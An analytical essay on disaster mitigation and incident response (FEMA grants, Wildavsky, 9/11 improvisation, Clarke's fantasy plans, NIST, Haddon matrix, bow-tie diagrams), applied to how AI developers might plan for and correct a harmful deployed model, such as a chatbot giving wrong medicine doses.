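FEMA's Hazard Mitigation Grant Program pays for recurrence reduction. The plan comes before the disaster, the money comes after it, and the project protects people from a later one. It works as follows:

1. Before any disaster, the state identifies its significant hazards and writes a mitigation plan, which FEMA must approve. Towns that want money for projects need approved plans of their own.
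2. After a disaster, the governor asks the president to declare a major disaster and can request mitigation money at the same time. FEMA makes a recommendation, but the president may ignore it.
3. If the president approves the request, the state and FEMA sign an agreement on the terms. FEMA estimates how much federal assistance the disaster will require in total, and a formula turns this estimate into a maximum for mitigation grants.
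4. Towns propose projects to the state, which ranks them and forwards them to FEMA. Homeowners cannot apply, but their local government can do so on their behalf.
5. FEMA approves projects that are cost-effective and substantially reduce future damage. The federal government pays up to 75 percent of the cost, and the state, the town or another source pays the rest.
6. The grant period ends no later than 48 months after applications close.

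The formula is a sliding scale. If *A* is the estimated federal assistance for the disaster and *G* is the maximum for mitigation grants, both in billions of dollars, then:

| Estimated assistance | Maximum for mitigation grants |
|---|---|
| *A* up to 2 | *G* = 0.15*A* |
| *A* from 2 to 10 | *G* = 0.30 + 0.10(*A* − 2) |
| *A* from 10 to 35.333 | *G* = 1.10 + 0.075(*A* − 10) |

A disaster that requires $3 billion of federal assistance therefore brings up to $400 million for mitigation. With a 75 percent federal share, this can support projects worth about $533 million. According to FEMA, states with an "enhanced" mitigation plan, which must meet a higher standard, can receive a flat 20 percent instead, which in this example would add another $200 million. Under the U.S. Code, the higher rate applies only if the plan is in effect when the president declares the disaster, so a state cannot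 qualify by improving its plan afterwards.

The projects need not relate to the disaster that released the money. Horn points out that a state could use a grant that followed wildfires in one county to reduce flooding in another. The disaster determines how much the state may spend, and the state chooses which of its known hazards to address. But a project must leave people better protected than they were before, so the program does not pay to restore a building to its former condition.

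Buying people's homes is the most drastic kind of project. The U.S. Code's *Hazard mitigation* (2020) requires land that a town buys with a flood mitigation grant to remain open space permanently, with exceptions for a few structures such as public toilets. The federal government will not pay disaster aid for that land again. Maui Now's *FEMA approves $15M for Maui wildfire mitigation work* (2026) reports that in October 2026 FEMA approved more than $54 million for Rancho Palos Verdes in California to buy and demolish 27 homes damaged by a landslide. That is about $2 million a home, but it prevents the landslide from damaging those homes again.

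### The gap in new grants since March 2025

The president can refuse a request for money from the program, although for decades presidents almost never did. In April 2025 President Trump approved a disaster declaration for floods in Virginia but turned down the governor's request for mitigation money. This was the first such refusal in at least 27 years, according to Scientific American's *Trump Quietly Halts Money to States for Preventing Disaster Damage*.

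The Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* (2026) found that, by mid-January 2026, no new major disaster had received money from the program since 18 March 2025. Three disasters had qualified between Trump's return to office and that date, for a combined maximum of almost $82 million in funding. FEMA had committed only $740,185 of this, to cover management costs in Kentucky.

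FEMA also nearly stopped approving mitigation projects from earlier disasters. In *Hazard Mitigation is Back, Baby!*, Rumbach used FEMA's public data to show that approvals across its mitigation programs fell from roughly $200 million a month in January 2025 to almost nothing by midyear. Supporters of the change argued that FEMA should focus on preparedness and response and leave mitigation and recovery to the states.

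Approvals picked up again in 2026, almost entirely through this program. On 24 April FEMA announced more than $137 million for over 50 projects (listed in FEMA's *Over $137 Million in Federal Funding Announced to Help States* (2026)) and said it was working through a backlog of requests. In October it announced about $70 million more, including the landslide purchases and $15 million to help Hawaii manage applications after the 2023 Maui wildfires.

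This money largely helped places that had been waiting since earlier disasters, while new disasters still brought no mitigation grants. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the declarations Trump approved in one week of April 2026 included mitigation grants. The Revolving Door Project (2025), an advocacy group highly critical of the administration, keeps a running record of disaster decisions. It still listed new mitigation grants as suspended on 29 October 2026, by which time Trump had issued 96 major disaster declarations.

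Washington state was among those refused mitigation aid, after floods in December 2025 damaged nearly 4,000 homes there and led to evacuation orders for more than 100,000 people. Rick Larsen, a congressman from the area, complained that a disaster declaration helps people recover from the last flood, while mitigation helps them survive the next one (OPB's *Trump administration denies mitigation aid after Washington state floods* (2026)).

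A state can therefore meet all the program's requirements before a disaster and still receive nothing afterwards. A late grant is also less useful than a prompt one, because a family that has already rebuilt at the old height is unlikely to rebuild again. Anyone copying this arrangement would be wise to release the money automatically, or at least to make some of it available without a request.

### What happens when nobody has identified the hazard

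Even if every president approved every request, the program would still start from known hazards, as FEMA's other mitigation planning does. The U.S. Code requires states to choose their measures after evaluating natural hazards, so no town will propose a project against a hazard that nobody has identified. States can spend wildfire money on floods, but that doesn't help them prepare for unidentified hazards, because they already knew about both.

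Parts of the method would still work for a new hazard once somebody had described it. The state would have an official in charge of mitigation, an agreed way of dividing the costs and a process for comparing projects. Some projects would also help in emergencies that nobody has imagined. The April 2026 awards include six permanent generators for fire services in Horry County, South Carolina, which would help in many such emergencies because they can supply power whatever has cut off the mains. The awards also include new ceiling grids for schools in Anchorage, Alaska, which would help in very few because they are designed to stop fittings from falling on pupils in an earthquake.

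The first disaster of a new kind reveals the hazard, so planners can use their whole method from then on. For an AI developer, this would mean reserving engineers and money for the period after an incident without deciding in advance what they will fix. This helps, provided that the first incident leaves people able to act and that later ones are similar enough for its lessons to apply.

### Anticipation and resilience

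The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known argument for general capacities in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning from them how to recover. A flood embankment is an example of anticipation, while a rescue service that can deal with floods, fires and collapsed buildings is closer to resilience.

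Wildavsky thought governments relied too much on anticipation. Most predicted dangers never arrive, and money spent guarding against them is not available for the ones that do. General resources such as knowledge, wealth and capable organisations can help with whatever danger does occur. He also valued small failures because people learn from them. He thought a society that allowed no trial without a prior guarantee of safety would learn little and might end up less safe. He still thought anticipation made sense when people could predict a danger with some confidence and knew what to do about it.

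Suppose the river town can afford either an embankment, which would prevent all flood damage, or a rescue service, which would prevent a quarter of the damage from any disaster. The embankment is the better buy if floods account for more than 25 percent of the town's expected losses. According to the town's records, which cover only known hazards, floods account for 40 percent, which favors the embankment. If hazards that nobody has identified would add as much expected damage again, the true share for floods is only 20 percent, and the rescue service is better.

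Nobody can measure the damage to expect from unidentified hazards, so people who accept this reasoning can still disagree about what to buy. The result also depends on how much harm people can undo or contain after the event. Even a flexible rescue service is useless if it would arrive too late to save anyone. Wildavsky's argument is therefore weakest for sudden or irreversible harm, where nobody can learn from a small failure first.

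The contrast is also less sharp than his terms suggest. Even resilience depends on foresight, because a town has to buy its boats and train its crews before it needs them. But the town needs to foresee only that something will go wrong and roughly what help people will want.

### Improvisation in New York

The attacks on New York on 11 September 2001 tested how much a city can do without a plan for what has happened. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, disaster researchers who studied the response in the city, describe two cases in which people improvised on a large scale.

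The first concerns the city's emergency operations centre, where officials coordinate the response to a disaster. It was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, close to the twin towers. Staff had to leave on the morning of the attacks, and the building collapsed late that afternoon. Officials worked from temporary quarters, then built a larger centre in a cruise-ship terminal at Pier 92 on the Hudson River. It was operating by 14 September, three days after the attacks.

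In *Elements of Resilience after the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003), Kendra and Wachtendorf conclude that the organisation survived the loss of its building. Its staff still knew their roles and whom to call in other agencies. The city also had plenty of equipment and space, which partly made up for the lack of a full backup centre. By luck, it had already arranged to use Pier 92 on 12 September for an exercise in handing out medicine after a biological attack, so it could manage the disaster response from there.

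The second case is the evacuation of Lower Manhattan by water. With subways, bridges and tunnels closed to most traffic, crowds gathered at the southern end of the island. Some ferries, tugs and other boats began picking people up before the Coast Guard radioed for all available boats. Roughly 150 vessels carried between 300,000 and 500,000 people away that day, most of them within about nine hours. No one had planned an evacuation of this kind or size. In *American Dunkirk* (2016), Kendra and Wachtendorf attribute its success largely to people who worked in the harbour every day. They knew the piers, the currents and one another, and could work out what to do without waiting for detailed orders.

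These numbers show how much people can organise in a few hours, but they do not measure lives saved. Most of the passengers had already escaped the towers or had never been in them, and needed a way home more than a rescue. New York was also unusually well placed to improvise because it had a busy harbour, a large city government and wealthy neighbours whose services were intact. A small town that lost its only operations room might have had nowhere to set up another. Researchers are also naturally interested in improvisation that worked, so two successes cannot show how often it fails.

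Both cases nevertheless suggest that preparation helps people improvise. The officials at Pier 92 could improvise because they had practised together, and the captains could because they had spent years on the water. Neither group had a plan for this event, but that mattered less than might have been expected.

### Fantasy documents and usable plans

The sociologist Lee Clarke is much more suspicious of planning. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he describes "fantasy documents", plans for events so large or unfamiliar that nobody has good reason to believe the plans would work. He thinks organisations write them mainly to persuade regulators, the public and sometimes themselves that a danger is under control. Many of the writers believe in their plans.

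One of his examples is the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Alyeska, the oil companies' consortium, had promised to have equipment at a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, the barge meant to carry the equipment was under repair and had been unloaded. The barge took more than twice as long as promised to arrive. Better maintenance would have solved only part of the problem, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from so large a spill on open water. The planners had treated a huge spill as a bigger version of the small ones that crews knew how to clean up.

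Clarke found the same step in other plans. American officials who planned for nuclear war compared it to a very large natural disaster, and the company that built the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island compared an evacuation after a reactor accident to evacuations that had gone well elsewhere. In each case the planners claimed that an unprecedented event was similar to a familiar one, and then relied on people's confidence about the familiar one.

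This is a serious objection to all-hazards planning, which also relies on claims of similarity. A planner who says that evacuation is much the same after a flood and after a chemical spill is making the kind of comparison that Clarke distrusts. Some of these comparisons are sound, however, and planners can find out which by testing them. A town can learn in one afternoon whether its buses can clear a street when the wind is blowing towards the usual shelter. But nobody could hold a realistic drill for recovering 11 million gallons of oil, and Alyeska had no past success to cite. In such cases planners should admit that the response will probably fail, which makes prevention more important.

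Clarke chose striking failures, so his book does not show what proportion of emergency plans are fantasies. Writing a plan may also do some good even if the finished document is useless. FEMA considers the planning process and the relationships it builds as important as the document, and the recovery of New York's operations centre supports this. But these benefits don't excuse a misleading document. If a regulator allows a dangerous activity because it believes an unworkable plan will work, the plan has increased the risk.

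The clearest sign of a usable plan is that an outsider could check it. Such a plan names the person responsible for each major task and a deputy, the equipment they will use, where that equipment is today, and how long the work should take. Alyeska's plan included a promise of this kind, and an unannounced drill would have shown that the barge wasn't ready. Planners should also write down their assumptions, including how many staff will turn up and what they will do if the operations room is gone, so that people notice when one stops being true.

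FEMA warns against long, detailed plans that responders don't use and against plans too general to direct anyone. Other common mistakes it lists are making inaccurate assumptions about resources and planning only for professionals while ignoring other people's wish to help. In New York, planning only for professionals would have left out most of the boats. A usable plan therefore gives volunteers someone to report to and lets people at the scene depart from it when the facts require.

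Drills can show whether people are able to carry out a plan, but only if the organisers allow them to go wrong. When everyone has rehearsed and all the equipment and the right people are in place, an exercise mostly tests how well they rehearsed. Organisers learn more by removing something without notice, such as the person in charge or the main radio channel, and recording what fails. AI companies could test their emergency plans the same way. For example, a developer could ask whoever is on duty on a Sunday night to restore last month's model, and time them.

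## A separate stage or failed prevention

A developer that can restore an earlier version of its model at any hour has prepared for an incident. A critic might say that it should have put the same effort into prevention, and that a company only rolls back a model once its safety work has failed. Judging whether this criticism is fair requires knowing what would make the work after an incident a separate stage.

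### Five tests of a stage

A city's fire service and its building inspectors both protect people from fire, but they do separate jobs. Inspectors work to a timetable, while firefighters respond when somebody reports a fire. Firefighters aim to save people and put the fire out, and their commander can clear a building without asking its owner. The city pays for crews and engines even in a month without fires, and it judges them by how fast they arrive and what they save. These differences suggest that a distinct stage has its own trigger, aim, people with authority, resources and measure of success. The table applies these five tests to the work after an AI incident.

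| Test | Harm limitation | Repair | Recurrence reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sign that harm is under way | Evidence that somebody has suffered a loss | Findings about the cause |
| Aim | To stop the damage | To restore service and make good the losses | To make future events rarer or less harmful, as in prevention |
| Authority | Someone on duty who can withdraw the model | Someone who can contact customers and offer money | Usually the managers already in charge of testing and release |
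| Resources | Staff on call, an earlier version ready to run | Records of conversations, insurance or a fund | Engineers' time, usually taken from other work |
| Measure of success | How soon the harm stopped | How many victims the company found and compensated | How many incidents follow, and how bad they are |

Harm limitation passes all five tests in a company that has prepared for it, though its success is easy to mismeasure. Suppose the chatbot that gave wrong doses received its faulty update at 9 on Monday morning, hospital staff noticed and reported the problem at 3 on Tuesday afternoon, and the developer blocked questions about doses by 4. The chatbot gave dangerous advice for 31 hours, but a developer that measured from the first report would record only one hour.

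Repair has its own clear trigger and aim, since tracing poisoned children has little in common with testing a model. If it fails, the more likely cause is a lack of authority or resources. An on-call engineer may be able to withdraw a model but not to promise a family money, and a company that deletes conversations immediately can't search them for victims.

Recurrence reduction has the weakest claim to being a separate stage. It has the same aim and measure of success as prevention, and usually the same staff. Its trigger isn't unique either, because a near miss or another company's incident can prompt the same work. The American mitigation grants fund it separately, but they pay for projects a state could have carried out before the disaster. Recurrence reduction is better described as prevention that begins with new information.

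A company with nobody on call and no money in reserve would also fail the harm limitation tests for authority, resources and measures of success, because these depend on what the company has arranged. The company would be neglectful, but stopping harm would still differ from preventing it in its trigger and aim, which come from the nature of the work.

### The argument for a stage

The case for planning the aftermath separately can be put as follows:

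1. Prevention never reduces residual risk to zero.
2. Acting on that risk once an event has begun takes different work from prevention.
3. People can prepare for this work without knowing what will cause the event.
4. Therefore, developers should plan and fund it as a stage.

One could object that some risks are zero, since a model with no connection to a boiler can't turn off anyone's heating. But a developer that removed every function that might do harm would have no product left. A better objection is that a risk can be above zero and still be too small to justify funding a team to deal with it, as with the risk of a meteorite hitting the data centre.

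The premise therefore needs a condition about size. Let *p* be the chance of a serious incident in a year, *L* the harm it would do if nobody had prepared, *r* the share of that harm that preparation would avert, and *C* the yearly cost of preparing. Preparation is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. If an incident has a 5 percent chance of happening and would do $200 million of harm, and preparation would avert 30 percent of that harm, a developer could justify spending up to $3 million a year, unless the same money would avert more harm through prevention. These numbers are invented, and real developers can only guess at theirs. If the victims bear most of the harm, a company that counts only its own losses will use a much smaller *L* than the public would, and is therefore likely to prepare too little.

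A critic can object that mitigation and prevention are not different work, since the same people often do both. The engineer who built a filter before release may also tighten it afterwards, especially in a company of twenty people. However, surgeons perform both planned and emergency operations, and hospitals still run emergency departments because patients arrive without notice and someone has to decide quickly on poor information. The objection is much stronger against recurrence reduction, such as the new test for units of measurement.

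People can only partly prepare for a disaster without knowing its cause. The South African government's *Key Principles for a Disaster-Management Policy*, part of a 1998 discussion paper, compares two floods. In 1981 a severe flood killed 104 people in Laingsburg, where residents had never experienced one. Relatively few people died in the 1994 floods in Ladysmith, where low-lying areas flood often. The paper attributes the difference largely to what residents knew. Two towns can't prove this, since the floods themselves may have differed, but people plausibly prepare best for what they have already seen. AI developers have the same difficulty. For example, a rollback doesn't fix a fault that every earlier version shares. But a list of customers to warn and a rule about who may withdraw the model are useful whatever the fault is.

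Someone who accepts all three premises might still doubt the conclusion, because even if mitigation needs its own plan and budget, perhaps the department that handles prevention could manage it too. The best reason for separating them is that prevention has a deadline. Before a release, rehearsing a rollback takes engineers' time away from the tests that are holding up the launch, and the tests will usually take priority over an incident that may never happen. A separate budget protects time for the rehearsal. This argument depends on how companies behave, and a well-run company might not need the protection.

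### The argument that it is failed prevention

People on the other side do not oppose rollbacks or ambulances. They object to giving the aftermath a respectable place in the plan:

1. Every incident reveals something that somebody could have done earlier to prevent it.
2. When an organisation treats the aftermath as a normal stage, its staff come to expect incidents and to count a well-handled one as a success.
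3. Attention and blame then move from the decision that allowed the incident to the quality of the response.
4. Therefore, organisations should treat each incident as failed prevention.

Much of the support for this argument comes from the software industry. Because companies can send out corrections over the internet, many release programs with faults they know about, and customers put up with it. A company that is good at corrections has less reason to be careful about releases, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Stop going around in circles* (Bosher, Chmutina and Van Niekerk, 2021) repeats an earlier warning by Bosher that the label "natural disaster" makes it too easy for governments to absolve themselves, as if nature were at fault. The label "incident stage" could do the same for an AI company by making harm look like an expected phase that nobody caused.

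The argument also fits Kroll and colleagues' finding that in famous disasters, somebody usually knew of the hazard and failed to act. If most incidents are like that, a developer's first duty after one is to find out who knew, and a smooth rollback can hinder this by making the matter look closed.

The critic's argument is weakest where it moves from "could have" to "should have". Suppose a developer's engineers list 500 equally plausible faults and have time to test for 400 before release. If one of the other 100 causes an incident, the engineers did omit a relevant test. But if they could not have known which 100 to leave out, they did not choose badly. The critic may well be right that the company should have delayed the release until they had tested for all 500. More time would not have helped with an unforeseeable fault, though, because it would not have been on the list.

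The claim that stages make incidents look normal is about psychology, and there is little evidence for it. Bosher and colleagues describe a common pattern in which governments and businesses spend heavily on responding to recurrent disasters and little on reducing the risk. In England, for example, insurers are typically unwilling to pay for flood-resistant materials when they repair a flooded house. The critics fear this behaviour, but dividing disaster work into stages need not be its cause. An insurer that expects the owner to change companies next year already has a sufficient reason not to pay for flood-resistant materials.

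### Can planning and blame be kept apart?

People who treat mitigation as a separate stage usually reply that planning for an incident and assigning blame for it are separate questions. A city can maintain a fire service and also prosecute arsonists. Blameless reviews and legal liability show how far this argument applies to companies.

Many software companies hold blameless reviews after an incident. The staff involved write down what they did, what they knew at the time and why it seemed reasonable, and are promised that they won't be punished for honest mistakes. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a mistyped command has a strong reason to leave it out of her account, and her colleagues then won't learn that such a mistake could bring the service down. Reviewers look hard for missed precautions, as the critics want, and the company plans its next response at the same meeting.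 An organisation can therefore treat an incident as failed prevention without blaming the people who were on duty.

But a review can be blameless in a way that suits the company. If reviewers ask only which test was missing, they may never ask which executive cut the testing time from six weeks to two. Promising not to punish engineers helps reviewers get information, but extending that promise to the company would remove a reason for it to be careful. The company also has no right to make that promise on behalf of the people it has harmed.

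In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. An excellent response to an incident doesn't excuse a careless release, although it may reduce the damages by reducing the harm. So in principle, a developer can plan for incidents and remain fully liable for them.

Liability affects what people do after an incident. A lawyer may advise a company to delay a public warning because it will sound like an admission, or to keep its review short because the victims' lawyers may obtain it. American law tries to limit this effect. Federal courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that the defendant was negligent or the product defective, so that companies aren't discouraged from fixing faults. The victims' lawyers can still use the repair for some other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. Congress has also barred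 litigants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in lawsuits for damages, though they can use its investigators' factual reports.

These rules were needed because planning and blame are not naturally separate. Keeping them apart takes deliberate arrangements, which AI developers have not had long to build. A government can also tie them together on purpose. The South African government proposed, as one of its principles, to give no assistance to citizens who had failed to take proper precautions. That would encourage precautions, but it would also leave a careless parent's children without shelter after a flood. After an AI incident, somebody should help the victims before anyone has settled who was at fault.

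### The criticism of the disaster cycle

Disaster researchers have a similar dispute about the diagram that arranges the phases of emergency management in a circle. *Tracking the evolution of the disaster management cycle* (Coetzee and Van Niekerk, 2012) traces the phases back to Samuel Prince's 1920 study of Halifax, Canada, where two ships had collided in the harbour and caused a massive explosion. Prince divided what people did afterwards into an emergency period, a transition and a rehabilitation. For about fifty years researchers used such phases to describe how communities behave. In the 1970s, as losses from disasters grew, planners began to use the phases as instructions and arranged them in a circle. A group at the University of Bradford drew one of the first cycles in 1975, apparently without meaning to create a model for managers. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster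 Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) finds the logic of the cycle in the goals of the Hyogo Framework, the UN agreement that preceded Sendai.

The sociologist David Neal checked the phases against a tornado that hit Lancaster, Texas, in April 1994, killing three people and destroying 258 homes. For *Transition from Response to Recovery* (Neal 1995), a team reached the town within 36 hours, interviewed more than 20 people and recorded the days on which each activity started and stopped. The interviewers avoided the words "response" and "recovery" to avoid suggesting the answer. On the first two days most activity was response. For the next two to four days response and recovery went on together, and by the fifth or sixth day recovery predominated. Neal found no date on which response ended and recovery began.

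Some activities belonged to both response and recovery. Volunteers and prisoners clearing bricks from the town centre stacked them against a wall, instead of throwing them onto a heap or a truck, so that builders could use them months later. Recovery needs could also cut the response short. The Red Cross had to close its shelter in a school because the superintendent wanted to restart classes.

Neal (1997), in *Reconsidering the phases of disaster*, went on to argue that phases overlap, recur and have several dimensions, and that researchers should not define them as discrete periods. Few people dispute this general claim, although one moderate tornado is limited evidence for it. The governors' report of 1979 had already acknowledged that its four phases were not linear, and FEMA tells trainees that its five areas of work overlap and can take place before, during or after an incident. According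 to *The Disaster Cycle*, a lecture from California State University, Long Beach, critics such as Neal have objected mainly to the timing of the phases and much less to their order.

Bosher and colleagues make a different complaint, about drawing disaster management as a circle. The disaster is both the start and the end, so planners who follow the circle appear to need a disaster before they can begin reducing risk, and they arrive at another one however well they do. They quote the comedian Jon Stewart, who traced FEMA's version on television after Hurricane Katrina and found that it ended up "back in disaster". They call the circle defeatist and inaccurate, since a town can reduce its risk before a disaster has happened there, and may then never have one.

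In the argument about AI, Neal's criticism rules out a separate stage only if "stage" means a period of time, with a date on which repair takes over from harm limitation. A stage can still be a kind of work, and none of the five tests depends on dates. Bosher and colleagues are closer to the view that the aftermath is failed prevention, because they think the diagram itself encourages planners to accept the next disaster.

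### Two replacements for the cycle

The South African paper offers an expand-contract model, in which relief, recovery, prevention and the other kinds of work all run continuously and at the same time, each expanding or contracting as circumstances require. Relief expands straight after a flood, and recovery expands later, along with measures against the next flood. In a drought, which has no clear beginning or end, relief, recovery and mitigation may all expand at once. No kind of work ever stops completely, so local officials do some of this work every day and more when needed.

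Bosher and colleagues prefer a helix, a line that coils forward along a time axis and so never returns to where it started. Its height shows how much effort people are making. Each coil can contain a disaster, the recovery from it and the work of reducing risk. The coils shrink if each disaster does less harm than the one before, and grow if a poor recovery leaves people more exposed. Haiti is their example of growing coils. After the 2010 earthquake, land grabbing and market-led rebuilding may have worsened the damage from Hurricane Matthew in 2016. In their ideal case, the line contains no disaster because planners assessed the risks early and kept people out of danger.

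The models are useful for different decisions. A manager making short-term staffing decisions at an AI company would do better with the expand-contract model. When the chatbot gives out wrong doses, some engineers can start writing the missing test while others are still warning customers, without anyone first declaring the harm-limitation phase over. But the model would look the same for a company whose incidents got worse every year. The helix shows whether incidents are getting worse, so it would be more useful to a regulator or a board of directors. It gives little guidance on who should do what, and its users have to supply the units for its axes.

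Neither replacement eliminates the need for work after an event. The helix comes closest in its ideal case, but that case depends on planners having identified the hazards.

### How NIST replaced its incident cycle

Computer security went through a similar change in 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on handling cybersecurity incidents, such as break-ins and data theft. The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons fed back into preparation. Even that edition did not fully separate prevention from response, because it put preventive controls in the preparation phase, alongside training the response team.

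Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* why NIST dropped its circular model of incident response. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and organisations usually recovered within a day or two, so a separate team could realistically handle them and hold its review afterwards. Now incidents are frequent and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months. An organisation that waits until the end to share its lessons may be attacked again before it has learned from the current incident.

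The new model has three levels. The bottom level contains the functions NIST calls Govern, Identify and Protect, which cover setting policy, understanding risks and putting safeguards in place. The top level contains Detect, Respond and Recover. The middle level is for improvement, which takes lessons from all the other work at any time and feeds them back into it. The new edition also assigns roles to many people outside the response team, including lawyers, press officers and contractors.

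NIST now treats incident response as part of managing risk in general, but still marks it off as a separate stage. The activities at the bottom support incident response and are explicitly "not part of the incident response itself". The revision also keeps the provisions for authority, resources and preparation for an unknown cause. Nelson and colleagues still want a policy that states who may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they expect the organisation's leaders to provide the money. They accept that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, and suggest writing them for the most common incidents and for tasks that may be urgent in any emergency, such as restoring the system that lets staff log in.

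The separate phase for learning disappeared. In NIST's comparison of the editions, post-incident activity corresponds only to the improvement work that now goes on continuously. This agrees with the five tests, in which recurrence reduction had the weakest claim to be a stage.

An AI developer could reasonably choose either edition as its model. A small company with one serious incident every few years is in roughly the position NIST describes for 2012, and a trained team with a clear handover may suit it. A company whose chatbot serves hundreds of millions of people will be dealing with faults nearly all the time, so it can't wait for a quiet period to learn from them. NIST leaves the choice to each organisation, but expects larger ones that depend more on technology to gain more from continuous improvement.

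### Haddon's matrix

Injury researchers found a way to plan for both before and after an event without calling either stage a failure. Until the middle of the twentieth century, most research on accidents looked for mistakes by the people involved. Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, credits Hugh De Haven with shifting this focus. In 1942 De Haven published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. That study and his later work showed that the body can survive far more violent impacts than people had thought if the force is well distributed. Haddon concluded that most of the people who died in car crashes would have lived if their cars had protected them properly. A better dashboard can save a passenger even when a drunk driver is to blame for the crash.

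William Haddon, a doctor who became president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, turned this approach into a table. Its rows are the time before, during and after the event, and its columns are usually the person at risk, the thing that carries the harm, the physical surroundings and the social surroundings. For road crashes, *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* puts brakes and speed limits in the first row, crash barriers in the middle row, and first aid and rescue equipment in the last. According to *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, the old idea of accident prevention left out the many ways to reduce injuries when nobody can prevent the collision.

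A matrix for the chatbot's wrong doses might look like this:

| | Family | Chatbot | Physical surroundings | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Parents learn that doses depend on weight | The developer tests units of measurement | The bottle has a clear table of doses | Regulators set rules for medical advice |
| During | A parent checks the answer against the label | The developer blocks questions about doses | The syringe is too small for a tenfold dose | Hospitals report cases to the developer |
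| After | The parent takes the child to hospital | The developer searches its records for victims | The hospital has the antidote | An insurer or a fund pays the family |

Filling in the matrix's cells makes it harder to stop at the first cause identified. Several of the best measures here don't involve AI. A small syringe, for example, works no matter which chatbot made the mistake. However, the matrix doesn't show which measures to choose, and a developer could misuse it by assigning parents a job the developer should do itself.

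Public health workers also use the word "prevention" for all three rows. Queensland Health's *Haddon's matrix* calls treatment and rehabilitation after an old person's fall "tertiary prevention", meaning that they keep the injury from becoming worse or permanent. It distinguishes immediate care from long-term restoration, much as harm limitation differs from repair. In this usage, care after the fall is a stage of prevention, and needing to provide it does not mean the ambulance crew has failed.

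### The bow-tie diagram

Engineers in oil, chemicals and aviation often use a bow-tie diagram for the same purpose. They write an event in the middle, usually the moment people lose control of a hazard. On the left they list the threats that could cause it, each with the barriers meant to stop it. On the right they list the possible consequences, each with the barriers that would prevent or reduce it.

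For the chatbot, the event might be "the model gives a wrong dose". A faulty update is a threat on the left, and the test for units is a barrier against it. A poisoned child is a consequence on the right, where the barriers include the parent checking the dose against the label and the developer's warning.

The effect of a barrier is calculated the same way on both sides. Suppose a threat arises ten times a year and meets two barriers on the left, each of which fails one time in ten. If the barriers fail independently, the event happens 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. If a barrier on the right then fails one time in five, serious harm occurs 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years. Halving the failure rate of any one barrier, on either side, would halve the frequency of serious harm. But independence is a large assumption. If the developer's filter and its alarm rely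 on the same list of dangerous words, a phrase missing from that list will get past both.

Some disputes over the words also depend on where people put the event in the diagram. A parent who checks the label is mitigating if the event is a wrong answer, but preventing if the event is a child swallowing too much medicine. A developer can describe nearly everything it does as prevention by choosing a late enough event, or describe the same work as mitigation by choosing an early one. Anyone comparing two companies' claims should first check that both put the same event at the center of the diagram.

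For an unforeseeable incident, the left side will be incomplete, but the right side is easier to fill in. Engineers who didn't know that a missing temperature reading could leave a care home unheated could still have asked what would happen if the heating stopped for any reason. They could then have fitted an alarm that sounds when a bedroom gets too cold.

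## What can be done about a deployed model after an incident

Some of the barriers on the right-hand side of a bow-tie, such as the alarm in a care-home bedroom, belong to other people, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers also has some. It can turn users away, slow the model down, remove a feature or switch the model off. O'Brien and colleagues called these measures "deployment corrections" in September 2023, when there was very little public work on how to respond to a dangerous model already in use. Their list draws heavily on an earlier one by Shevlane and others, but they added a procedure for using it in an emergency.

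### The five corrections

The table applies the five corrections to the chatbot that told parents to give ten times the right dose.

| Correction | What the developer can do | Against the wrong doses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list | Admit only hospitals, whose staff can check the answers |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or connected applications | Little help, since one wrong answer can poison a child |
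| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter the model's answers, shorten the text it can take into account, train a dangerous ability out of it | Block any answer that contains a dose |
| Limits on use cases | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut the model off from outside tools | Forbid medical uses, including the pharmacy's app |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Withdraw the chatbot |

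Capping how often users can call the model is more useful against harms that need volume, such as mass-produced disinformation. An approved list of users lets a developer shut a model down for almost everyone without cutting off an ambulance service, but the developer should draw up the list in advance and has to know who its users are. It can identify paying customers fairly easily, but has more trouble identifying the people who use those customers' apps. Limits on use cases have a similar weakness, because a developer can't enforce a ban on medical use if it doesn't know that a customer is a pharmacy.

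Developers can also combine the corrections. For instance, they might remove a feature for everyone except outside auditors on the approved list. O'Brien and colleagues recommend having a range of narrow measures, partly because a company will hesitate less to use one of them than to order a shutdown.

### The four steps

The procedure has four steps, adapted from the 2012 NIST cycle that NIST has since replaced:

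1. Preparation: the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, decides who may act, and agrees with safety-critical customers what they will use if the model becomes unavailable.
2. Monitoring and analysis: staff keep testing the deployed model, follow users' reports and the news, and separate real incidents from false alarms.
3. Execution: they contain the harm, fix the cause, alert the authorities and move critical customers to their fallback.
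4. Recovery and follow-up: they test the repaired model, decide whether to bring it back, compensate customers and review what went wrong.

Responding to an incident involves fast containment and slower remediation. Containment stops the harm from spreading, and sometimes only requires closing an account. Remediation removes the cause, which can mean changing the model and then checking that the change worked and broke nothing else. If a user gets a model to design a dangerous pathogen and circulates the design, closing the account won't stop that design from spreading, but restricting everyone else's access to the model can still prevent a second one while engineers work on the model.

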